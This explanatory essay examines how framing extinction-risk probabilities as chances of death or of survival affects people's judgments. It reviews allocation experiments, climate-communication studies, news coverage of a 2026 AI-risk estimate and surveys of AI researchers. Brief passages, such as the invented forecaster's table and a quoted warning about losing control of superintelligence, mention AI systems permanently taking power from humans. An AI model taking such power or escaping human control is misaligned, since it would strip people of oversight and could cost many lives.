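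The project that adds the most percentage points is therefore not always the best one. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes, one with a 4 percent chance of survival and the other with a 40 percent chance. Suppose that one project would raise the 4 percent to 9, and another would raise the 40 percent to 80. With neither project, the overall chance of survival is 4% × 40%, or 1.6 percent. The first project would raise it to 9% × 40%, or 3.6 percent, and the second to 4% × 80%, or 3.2 percent. The 5-point improvement is better because it multiplies the overall chance by 2.25, while the 40-point improvement only doubles it.

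In general, let s be the chance of surviving a disaster if nobody spends anything on it, a the number of points the whole budget would add to that chance, and v the share of the budget it receives. The overall chance of survival is then

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁)(s₂ + a₂v₂)(s₃ + a₃v₃)

Elga and colleagues call *a* the addressability of a risk, and proved that the best plan depends only on the ratio *s/a* for each risk. Money does the most good where this ratio is lowest, that is, where survival is unlikely and spending helps a lot. Each dollar spent on a risk raises its ratio, so the director should fund the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio equals the next lowest, then fund both.

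In an invented case, three disasters are 90, 70 and 50 percent likely, and spending the whole $100 million budget on any one of them would cut its chance by 40 points. The survival chances are 10, 30 and 50 percent, and dividing them by 40 gives ratios of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25. The director should spend the first $50 million on the most likely disaster, which brings its ratio up to 0.75, and then split the other $50 million between that disaster and the 70 percent one. This allocation of $75 million, $25 million and nothing raises the overall chance of survival from 1.5 percent to 8 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for an even split.

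### Three descriptions of the same projects

Elga and colleagues generated 120 tasks like this one, with random numbers, and each participant did six of them. One group read how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. A second group read how likely we were to avoid each disaster and how much the money would increase that likelihood. A third read the survival wording plus a multiplying factor, which is how many times larger the chance of avoiding the disaster would be if the whole budget went to preventing it. They added the factor because it gives participants the ratio that the best plan depends on.

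| Group | People in the final sample | How the most dangerous disaster in the invented case would look |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality frame | 783 | 90% likely; the whole budget would reduce this by 40 points |
| Survival frame | 797 | 10% chance of avoiding it; the whole budget would add 40 points, making 50% |
| Survival frame with factors | 492 | The same, and the whole budget would multiply the chance by 5 |

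About 1,200 people started in each group, and the final samples exclude those who failed an attention check.

All three groups spread the money too evenly. They favored projects that could achieve more, but gave too little extra money to the disasters we were least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues found no significant difference between the wordings and concluded that the choice of wording did very little to help people find better plans.

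### Could the tests have found a difference?

One of the tests could not have detected a difference between the groups. Elga and colleagues calculated the average share of the budget that each project received in each task, which gave 360 shares per group, and compared the groups with a t-test, a standard check on whether two averages differ. The three shares in a task always add up to one, so their average is one third whatever people do, and t was 0.00 for every pair of groups. Even if everybody in the mortality frame had spent the whole budget on the most dangerous disaster and everybody in the survival frame had spent it on the safest, t would still have been zero. An analysis of variance, which also compared average shares, had the same flaw in its test of the wording.

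Because the shares depend on one another, Elga and colleagues also ran a Dirichlet regression, a method designed for shares that add up to one. The coefficient for the wording was 0.042 and was not significant (p = 0.65). The method is suitable, but the only other predictor was which of two models fitted people's choices best, so the regression did not account for how dangerous each disaster was. The most dangerous disaster comes first in some tasks and second or third in others, so a wording that moved money toward it would raise the first share in some tasks and lower it in others. Over 120 tasks these changes would mostly cancel out.

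The correlations are more informative. The average shares in the mortality frame correlated at 0.83 with those in the survival frame and at 0.90 with those in the survival frame with factors, so people in all three groups clearly favored many of the same projects. That is unsurprising, since they all saw the same 120 tasks and paid attention to how much a project could achieve. A correlation also misses some differences entirely. It would be a perfect 1 if people in one frame departed from an even split in the same direction as people in the other, but only half as far.

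Random noise also lowers a correlation, and it should have lowered the 0.90 more than the 0.83, because only about 25 people did each task in the version with factors, compared with about 40 in the survival frame. Yet the smaller group matched the mortality frame better. This hints that the plain survival wording changed what people did, though the people in the smaller group had passed a harder check and may just have answered more carefully.

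The best evidence of a framing effect comes from a model that Elga and colleagues fitted to people's choices. In the model, each risk has a score, which falls as its share of the total baseline survival rises and rises with its share of the total addressability:

score = −β_s × (s / sum of s) + β_a × (a / sum of a)

A risk with a higher score receives more money. The weight β_s measures how strongly people respond to the chance of surviving without any spending, and β_a how strongly they respond to what the money can do. If β_s were zero, people would ignore how dangerous a disaster was. The last column of the table applies each pair of weights to the invented case, where an even split would give the most dangerous disaster $33 million.

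| Choices the model was fitted to | Weight on baseline survival | Weight on addressability | Money for the most dangerous disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality frame | 0.97 | 2.39 | $41 million |
| Survival frame | 0.34 | 2.94 | $36 million |
| Survival frame with factors | 0.40 | 3.31 | $36 million |
| The best plans | 3.63 | 2.98 | $61 million |

(The exact best plan gives that disaster $75 million. The model only approximates it.)

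People responded weakly to baseline survival in the mortality frame, and their response fell by more than half in both versions of the survival frame. The correlation between their choices and the best plans also fell, from 0.74 to 0.52. A plausible explanation is that "90 percent likely" draws more attention to a disaster than "a 10 percent chance of avoiding it" does. The change in dollars was modest because people in every group stayed much closer to an even split than to the best plan.

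This is weaker evidence than a proper experiment on framing would provide. Elga and colleagues published the weights without margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop could be due to chance. They also didn't assign people to a frame at random, but collected the mortality answers in November 2023 and the survival answers in January 2024. The groups were probably similar, since the participants came from the same website under the same rules, but this isn't guaranteed. In the version with factors, 59 percent of people failed the attention check, compared with about 34 percent in the other groups, so its final sample is an unusually careful or numerate minority.

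The data are available, so anyone could check whether a disaster's danger affected the share it received more in one frame than in the other. Until somebody does, the study is poor evidence that framing makes no difference to how people think about extinction risks.

### How an improvement looks in each frame

The drop in the weights is more surprising given how the two frames present an improvement, such as a safety measure that cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent.

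| Measure | Death | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before | 10% | 90% |
| Chance after | 5% | 95% |
| Change in percentage points | −5 | +5 |
| Relative change | −50% | +5.6% |
| Odds before | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 |
| Odds after | 1 to 19 | 19 to 1 |
| Odds ratio | 0.474 | 2.11 |

A measure that cuts the risk of death from 10 to 5 percent halves that risk but raises the chance of survival by only 5.6 percent, from 90 to 95 percent. If the risk of death is d and a measure cuts it by a fraction r, the chance of survival grows by r × d/(1 − d). At a 10 percent risk, d/(1 − d) is one ninth, so the percentage change is nine times larger when an improvement is described as a lower risk of death than as a higher chance of survival. At a 1 percent risk, it is 99 times larger.

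The same is true of bad news. A forecaster who raises her p(doom) from 10 to 20 percent doubles it, while her estimate of the chance of survival falls by a ninth, from 90 to 80 percent.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Switching frames inverts this fraction, so the two odds ratios are reciprocals (0.474 × 2.11 is 1) and describe an improvement of the same size. Odds ratios are therefore the fairest of these relative measures, but they are easy to misread. A ratio of 2.11 can be misread as survival becoming twice as likely, when it has gone from 90 to 95 percent.

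When the risk of death is above 50 percent, a given reduction is proportionally larger as a change in the chance of survival than as a change in the risk of death. Cutting a 90 percent risk to 85 percent reduces it by only 5.6 percent but raises the chance of survival by half. Many of the disasters in Elga and colleagues' tasks had risks above 50 percent. In the invented case, spending the whole budget on the most dangerous disaster would multiply the chance of surviving it by 5, while spending it all on the least dangerous one would multiply that chance by only 1.8. In the mortality frame, the same spending would cut the most dangerous risk by 44 percent and the least dangerous by 80 percent.

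Participants chose worse in the survival frame, even when they could read the multiplying factor. If they had judged projects by relative change, they would have chosen better there, because the largest relative change in that frame points to the right disaster. They seem instead to have gone by the percentage points, which every version stated. The Geneva doctors and patients, who had to compare two death rates or two survival rates, reacted much more as though relative change mattered.

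For someone deciding how to reduce the total risk of extinction, the 5.6 percent figure is more useful, though it sounds unimpressive. If other dangers leave us an 80 percent chance of survival, cutting one further risk from 10 to 5 percent raises the overall chance from 72 to 76 percent, a 5.6 percent increase. The percentage increase would be the same whatever the other dangers were, as long as they were independent. "It halves the risk" is true only of that one danger.

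The study's numbers also make multiplying survival chances matter more than it usually would. In an online discussion, a reader pointed out that one of the paper's examples has disasters with probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which leaves less than a 0.1 percent chance of surviving them all. Elga agreed that the effect of multiplying is modest when we have at least a 90 percent chance of surviving each risk. By his calculation, adding a percentage point to a 90 percent survival chance does only 10 percent more good than adding one to a 99 percent chance. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 10 percent and other extinction risks are smaller, a director who ignored the baselines and chose by percentage points gained per dollar would lose little.

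### What a fixed budget leaves out

Dividing money is a narrow way to measure how people react to a risk. The participants accepted the probabilities as facts about an imaginary world, with no forecaster to distrust. Elga and colleagues did not ask whether the numbers were alarming or believable, or whether governments should act. Because everyone had $100 million to divide, a wording that made people want to spend twice as much on preventing extinction would not have shown up in the results. Attribute framing usually changes how good or bad something seems, which could affect the size of a budget without affecting how people divide it.

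In the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), researchers asked laypeople how bad human extinction would be and concluded that small changes in wording could shift the answers by leading more people to focus on the long-term consequences instead of the immediate harm. They suspected that such effects are especially large for extinction because the subject is difficult and most people have not thought about it much. They did not compare survival wording with mortality wording, so this is only indirect evidence about the wording of p(doom).

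A better test might put participants' own money at risk. The preprint *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* uses a game of 100 rounds in which the risk of extinction is 2.5, 5 or 10 percent, and a player who draws the extinction outcome loses all the bonus money earned so far. These risks are much closer to common estimates of p(doom) than the ones Elga and colleagues used. If researchers randomly assigned players to read either "10 percent chance of extinction" or "90 percent chance of survival" and let them choose how much of their bonus to spend on safety, they could also measure the size of the budget.

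### Uncertain climate losses

Climate change is the other large-scale danger on which psychologists have tested both wordings, this time asking whether people intend to act. In *The future that may (or may not) come*, Morton, Rabinovich and colleagues (2011) ran two studies, with 88 and 120 participants, to find out whether people use scientific uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. They varied both the frame of a climate prediction and how uncertain it was. The participants were British students, according to *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* (Kause, Bruine Bruin and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review that also gives the wordings.

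| Frame | Less uncertain | More uncertain | Effect of more uncertainty on intentions to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 80% likely to happen | 70%–90% likely to happen | Weaker |
| Positive | 20% likely not to happen | 10%–30% likely not to happen | Stronger |

All four versions describe the same forecast, apart from the width of the range. Yet giving a range instead of a single number weakened people's intentions to behave in environmentally friendly ways when the forecast was about harm, and strengthened them when it was about escaping harm. The second study traced this to efficacy, the feeling that one's own actions make a difference. Students who read that the damage was 70 to 90 percent likely expected less from cutting their own emissions than students who read that it was 80 percent likely. When the forecast was about escaping harm, the range made people's own efforts seem more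 worthwhile.

One possible reason is that a reader told there is a 10 to 30 percent chance of avoiding the damage may focus on the 30 and conclude that something can still be saved. A reader told there is a 70 to 90 percent chance of damage has to subtract to find the same 30 percent.

The evidence is thin. If Morton and colleagues split their participants evenly among the four versions, each group had about 22 people in one study and 30 in the other. With groups that small, the effect of the range would have to differ between the two frames by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.7 in the larger study, for the difference to be significant. That is more than the framing effect that Peng and colleagues found for a medicine, and about four times the differences in the British COVID-19 survey. Studies this small probably exaggerate any effect they find. Two studies with the same pattern are stronger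 evidence than one, but after 15 years there still seems to be no direct replication.

Kause and colleagues nonetheless draw advice from this finding. They recommend telling people that an event is "10%–30% likely" not to occur, because this may motivate them more than hearing that it is "70%–90% likely" to occur. They warn that their recommendations often rest on one or a few studies, and for this one they cite only Morton and colleagues. The recommendation also compares the two frames, whereas the main result was about the effect of a range within each frame. Someone who states a single figure should not expect the same benefit from the positive wording.

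Spence and Pidgeon (2010), in *Framing and Communicating Climate Change*, provide some support for the advice with a different kind of experiment. Messages about gains produced more favorable attitudes to reducing climate change than messages about losses, and made its effects seem more severe. But the gain messages also caused less fear, and people remembered less of them.

Even if Morton and colleagues were right about climate change, their result would be hard to transfer to AI. The disaster in their study was 80 percent likely, so the positive frame offered a small chance of escape that people might want to increase. With a p(doom) of 10 percent, the positive frame is a 90 percent chance of survival, which could just as easily make action seem unnecessary.

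The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) tried two wordings for a danger that was, like most estimates of AI catastrophe, less likely than not. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that focus groups read either that there was about an 80 percent chance that the people most exposed to a substance stayed within the safe level, or that there was about a 20 percent chance that they exceeded it. The first wording barely changed people's opinions of the risk. The second made people reconsider, and some then thought the risk was higher while others thought it was lower. The groups were small and tried only one statement in both frames, so this is little more than an anecdote, but it suggests that a mortality frame does not always push everyone the same way.

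### Newer and larger climate experiments

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a large modern test. Its eight preregistered experiments had 4,150 participants in total. In one, 802 British adults each read one of four forecasts about whether global warming would reach 3°C. Every forecast was attributed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

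| Forecast | Scientists out of 100 whom people expected to agree | People who focused on warming reaching 3°C | Average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10–33% probability that it will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| A small probability that it will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| Unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| Likely not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

Comparing the 10–33 percent forecast with "likely not" is close to comparing the mortality and survival frames, though it also replaces numbers with a word. (In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent.) The wording had a large effect on what people thought about and on how many scientists they expected to agree, but no significant effect on concern. With about 200 people in each group, concern differed between the two forecasts by 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way.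 A large effect on concern is therefore unlikely here, but one as small as the effects in the British COVID-19 survey remains possible.

In another of the experiments, with 873 people, participants were more concerned after reading that a change in temperature or rainfall had "a small probability" than after reading that it was "unlikely", by roughly half a standard deviation. The 802 people in the other experiment were equally concerned after either phrase, although Juanchich and colleagues write that "unlikely" consistently reduced concern. The two experiments used different forecasts, but nobody knows whether that is why the results differ.

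Such phrases may also affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier computer-game study in which players were less likely to evacuate an area when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability" of happening.

The effect on perceived agreement fits the idea of information leakage. In a 2010 study by two of the same researchers, people were more likely to describe a 30 percent chance as "unlikely" when somebody had just estimated 50 percent, and as "a chance" when somebody had just estimated 10 percent. A listener who hears "unlikely" can therefore reasonably suspect that the speaker is contradicting a higher estimate. When 481 people imagined a television discussion among climate scientists, 48 percent thought that a scientist who called a 3°C rise "unlikely" disagreed with the others, compared with 22 percent when the scientist said there was "a small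 possibility" of it.

The survival frame can also suggest agreement among scientists. In an experiment with 497 people, Juanchich and colleagues compared forecasts that an outcome was "unlikely" with forecasts that its complement was "likely". For example, one forecast said that a rise of more than 2°C was unlikely, and its counterpart said that a rise of less than 2°C was likely. People expected more scientists to agree with the "likely" version and thought it had better evidence behind it. They rated the forecast that warming was "likely not" to reach 3°C poorly, perhaps because of the word "not".

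The same could be true of a forecast about AI. "There is a 90 percent chance that AI will not cause human extinction" may sound like one side of an argument, while "there is a 90 percent chance that humanity survives" may sound like something most experts believe. Both use the survival frame and report the same estimate, so a researcher testing that frame on p(doom) would need to try more than one wording.

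## The claim of a "more than 10 percent" chance that AI kills everyone

In September 2026, one researcher's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone reached millions of people who had never heard the term p(doom). He stated it in the mortality frame, and reporters changed it as they passed it on.

The story began on Tuesday, September 8, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, working on the early training of language models. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* covers his posts at length. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he did not give a probability.

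Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was right. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI smarter than the smartest people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post soon had more than 110 million views and that Hubinger's support made it far more explosive.

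### How the number changed in retelling

Hubinger's estimate was a personal opinion, gave a lower bound and covered a period of about ten years. Financial Express reported all three points. It explained that the figure was not Anthropic's official estimate and that Hubinger had since described the risk from today's models as low. Other outlets left out at least one of the three.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, omitted "more than" and added that the estimate applied "without proper safeguards". The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* also omitted "more than". The newspaper's summary included it, but credited the estimate to several researchers and changed the deadline to "this decade". A columnist in The Irish Times wrote that a "whistleblower" at Anthropic had forecast a more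 than 10 percent chance that all humans would be dead by the next World Cup, in 2030.

| Version | Whose estimate | Chance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | People building AI | No number | End of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Maxwell, headline | One Anthropic researcher | 10% | Within 10 years |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | Anthropic's safety researchers | More than 10% | This decade |
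| The Irish Times | A "whistleblower" | More than 10% | 2030 |

The last version seems to combine Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's number. Coxon was the one who had resigned in protest, and other reports had already attached the year 2030 to his warning, including Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* in Croatia. "The next decade" can also mean either the next ten years or the 2030s.

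The columnist's change of date made the near-term danger sound about two and a half times as large as Hubinger's number implies, if the risk is the same every year. A constant risk that reaches 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, or roughly 4 percent by the middle of 2030. To reach 10 percent by then, it would have to be about 2.8 percent a year. Hubinger may not think the risk is constant, and he was talking about future systems, so his own figure for 2030 could be lower or higher than 4 percent.

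The word "could" added another ambiguity. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combined the two halves of Hubinger's post into one phrase. Read literally, a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone is the chance that AI becomes able to do so, which must be at least as high as the chance that it does. Most readers probably took the phrase to mean that AI would kill everyone, and Hubinger probably meant that too.

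When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, discussed the claim on the BBC that week, the figure was 10 percent rather than "more than 10 percent". He said this "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

These changes differ from framing effects because they alter the forecast itself. They also make framing effects harder to detect in real news. If people worried more after reading the Irish column than after reading the original post, the earlier deadline alone would be enough to explain the difference.

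### One flight in ten

To explain how the estimate sounds outside the AI companies, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. Inside a lab, according to the article, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented.

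The aircraft comparison gives readers an idea of what is normal, which a bare forecast does not. Everybody knows that airliners almost always land safely, so "a 90 percent chance that the next generation of aircraft is safe" sounds nearly as bad as "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe". In the basketball experiment by Leong and colleagues, people who knew what was normal reacted less to the wording, and the comparison may work in a similar way. If so, it makes the estimate more alarming in both frames but reduces the difference between them.

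It also determines which standard the reader applies. In the 1982 lung cancer experiment, most participants chose surgery even though it killed 10 patients in 100 almost immediately, because the imaginary patients already had cancer. An airline passenger has no comparable reason to accept that risk, since another plane will leave in an hour. People who think humanity urgently needs advanced AI would say it is more like the patient, while people who think we can wait would say it is more like the passenger. They disagree about what happens if nobody builds the technology, and rewording the 10 percent doesn't settle that.

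### What "AI does not kill everyone" includes

An accurate survival version of Hubinger's estimate would be "there is a less than 90 percent chance that AI does not kill all humans in the next ten years". This wording is awkward, which helps explain why nobody put it in a headline.

The Irish columnist did write a survival version, ending the column with the joking good news that the odds on humans still existing by 2030 are "almost 90 per cent". The joke works because readers had assumed that the odds were close to 100 per cent. "Almost" correctly puts the odds below 90 per cent, but it suggests they are only just below, whereas Hubinger set no upper limit on the risk. The chance that humans still exist also depends on nuclear war, pandemics and everything else that could kill us, which Hubinger's estimate did not cover.

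Humanity avoids extinction even if only one person survives, so the probability of avoiding extinction is not the probability of rebuilding a civilization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws this distinction. The probability of avoiding extinction also depends on the period it covers. Someone who says that AI will not kill everyone by 2036 leaves open whether it will in 2037.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates outcomes by whether humanity can recover. A catastrophic risk affects roughly a tenth or more of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery. An existential risk permanently prevents humanity from reaching its potential. That includes extinction, but also permanent disempowerment by AI systems or a totalitarian government that can never be removed.

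A forecast that humanity will "survive" AI can include outcomes in which a large share of people die. The Irish Times reports that superforecasters and other experts put the chance that AI causes extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 percent, and the chance that it kills at least a tenth of the population at 2.1 percent. The second figure includes the first, so the chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of the population but not everyone is about 1.7 percent. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from separate questions. Summarizing the first figure as a "99.6 percent chance that humanity survives AI" would be correct, but it would hide these disasters, which the same forecasters consider more than four times as likely as extinction.

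These figures leave out permanent loss of control. The next table does include it, for an invented forecaster whose estimates for the next ten years cover every possibility:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 12% |
| AI kills most people, but some survive | 8% |
| Most people live, but AI systems permanently hold power | 15% |
| Humans stay in charge, but life is worse than today | 10% |
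| Humans stay in charge, and life is as good as today or better | 55% |

This forecaster can truthfully give several numbers for p(doom), depending on what she counts as doom:

| What counts as doom | Chance of doom | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 12% | 88% |
| Most or all people die | 20% | 80% |
| Most or all people die, or AI permanently holds power | 35% | 65% |
| Anything worse than today | 45% | 55% |

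A careless conversion can make a forecast sound too hopeful or too gloomy. If the forecaster gives a 12 percent chance that everyone dies, and a reporter writes that there is an 88 percent chance that things turn out fine, the reporter overstates the chance of a good outcome by 33 points. If she gives her p(doom) as 35 percent, and a reporter writes that there is a 65 percent chance that humanity survives, the reporter understates the chance of survival by 23 points, because humanity survives in most of the futures that she counts as doom. The mistake is easier to make in the survival frame, because "survives" sounds like the opposite of every kind of doom.

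The chance that humanity survives is also higher than the chance that any particular person does. If nine people in ten die in the second outcome of the first table, a typical person's risk of being killed by AI is 12 percent plus nine tenths of 8 percent, or about 19 percent. When a surgeon says that 90 percent of patients survive, a patient can take that as an estimate of her own chance. A listener may easily take an 88 percent chance that humanity survives the same way, although it is a much poorer guide to whether she herself will survive.

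Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, distinguished losing control of AI from mass death. Axios quotes him as expecting that we will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if we build it without more robust alignment. He added that "most people could die" in that case. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) also quotes him on the loss of control, although its headline is about extinction. To convert his statement into a chance of survival, we would need to know how likely he thinks it is that someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and how likely it is that everyone dies if they do.

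A condition such as Maxwell's "without proper safeguards" has a similar effect. Suppose the risk is 10 percent without safeguards and 2 percent with them, and the two situations are equally likely. The overall risk is then 6 percent, so the chance of avoiding the disaster is 94 percent. "A 90 percent chance that AI doesn't kill everyone" would describe only the world without safeguards.

### Statements about both outcomes

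Stating both the chance of survival and the chance of death should make it harder to react to only one of them. Public estimates of AI risk mostly circulate with only the chance of a bad outcome. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives Amodei's range as 10 to 25 percent.

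Subtraction gives 75 percent for Amodei and 80 percent for Musk, but not the outcomes those numbers describe. The complement of "really, really badly" includes futures that are mediocre or only fairly bad. A speaker who paired "a 25 percent chance that things go really badly" with "a 75 percent chance that they go really well" would also be claiming that nothing in between can happen. The invented forecaster could pair 35 percent with 65 percent, but she thinks only 55 percent of futures are as good as today or better.

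Writers can also describe both outcomes in words. A Bloomberg article, which appeared in Greek on Insider.gr, asked whether AI will kill us all. Its best answer was "nobody knows", and its second-best was probably not, although the odds remain worryingly high. That second answer ends on the danger. "The odds are worryingly high, but it probably won't happen" contains the same two claims and sounds calmer.

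Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A coin toss brings to mind both extinction and survival, which are equally likely at 50 percent. But people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, as many participants in the American retirement survey seem to have done when they gave themselves a 50 percent chance of living to 75.

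In the same series of interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at no less than 10 percent and called that absurdly high. The statement is one-sided, but listeners don't have to infer his attitude from the frame because he stated it.

Coxon wrote that senior people at the companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid. Anyone who believes him could treat an executive's "75 percent chance that it goes well" as public relations, so the survival frame might reassure people less than it does when a doctor uses it.

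### How the question changed experts' answers

Hubinger's estimate was personal. For a broader sample, reporters turn to AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks the question in the mortality frame but has varied other parts of the wording.

For the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 people. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. IFLScience reported the 5 percent as the mean, which made the average researcher sound much less worried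 than the survey had found.

Another version of the question set a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5 percent. A third version asked about the same outcome as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave a probability of more than 10 percent. The version about losing control had the highest share. Since more than half of its respondents gave more than 10 percent, its median must have been at least 10 percent, twice that of the general question.

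Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. The answers therefore look incoherent, although different groups probably gave them, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. One explanation is that naming a cause gives people a story to think about, much as asking about living to 85 makes people think of reasons they might. The extra detail seems to have raised the researchers' estimates even though they were experts on AI.

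The doubled median makes the effect look larger than it was. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5 or exactly 10 percent, and a few different answers can move the median from one to the other. The share who gave more than 10 percent differed by only about 10 percentage points between the highest and lowest versions. So AI Impacts could fairly write, in a post that DailyAI reproduces, that asking in different ways had produced "consistent answers".

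AI Impacts also asked how good or bad human-level AI would be for people, and 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. This share is lower than for any of the three extinction questions, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. Respondents also had to consider good outcomes, and more than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones. Considering both may have lowered respondents' estimates of bad outcomes. The evidence is slight, because this question also assumed that human-level AI would exist, and its share is only a few points below the lowest of the others.

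AI Impacts published the newest edition of its survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. It invited 19,874 researchers, about 10 percent replied, and 1,580 of those remained in the analysis, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

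| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |

Over a year, the median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. Across all three versions, 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10 percent, so the median only just reached that figure. If two or three in every hundred had answered 5 percent instead, the median would have stayed below 10. Reporters who want to show that experts are becoming more worried will prefer the median, and those who want to show that little has changed will prefer the mean.

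Naming loss of control as the cause had a small effect compared with the gap between two answers about dates in the same survey. Researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should be close together. AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart, though differences in the definitions may explain part of the gap.

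*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the general AI Impacts question about extinction to 241 models from 33 developers, asking each for a probability, a range and a short explanation. The 10 percent in the title matches the newest median for human researchers, but this is weak support for the estimate because the models learned from text written by people, including reports of the earlier surveys. None of these surveys of people or models seems to have asked for the chance that humanity *avoids* extinction and disempowerment.

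### What the AI message tests measured

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages warning about AI to find out which would make people take action, such as signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

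Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether any of them works. One theme would come last whether all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition or none did. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. One message about a chatbot that made a user doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have scored in the middle.

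Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. If they are right, the survival frame might hold people's attention better, because it does not mention death. It might also worry them less, so that more people listen but fewer feel a need to act. The test cannot show whether either effect occurs, because the researchers did not compare the two frames.

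The test also took place before September 2026. Coxon's post shows that a warning about extinction can attract enormous attention, at least when it comes from someone who has just quit his job over the risk, but it doesn't show that the attention led people to act.

Kestin and Soares measured how people's estimates changed at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, which took about an hour, the audience answered the AI Impacts question with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times.

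| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The mean estimate rose by about six points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it. Of the 15 who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

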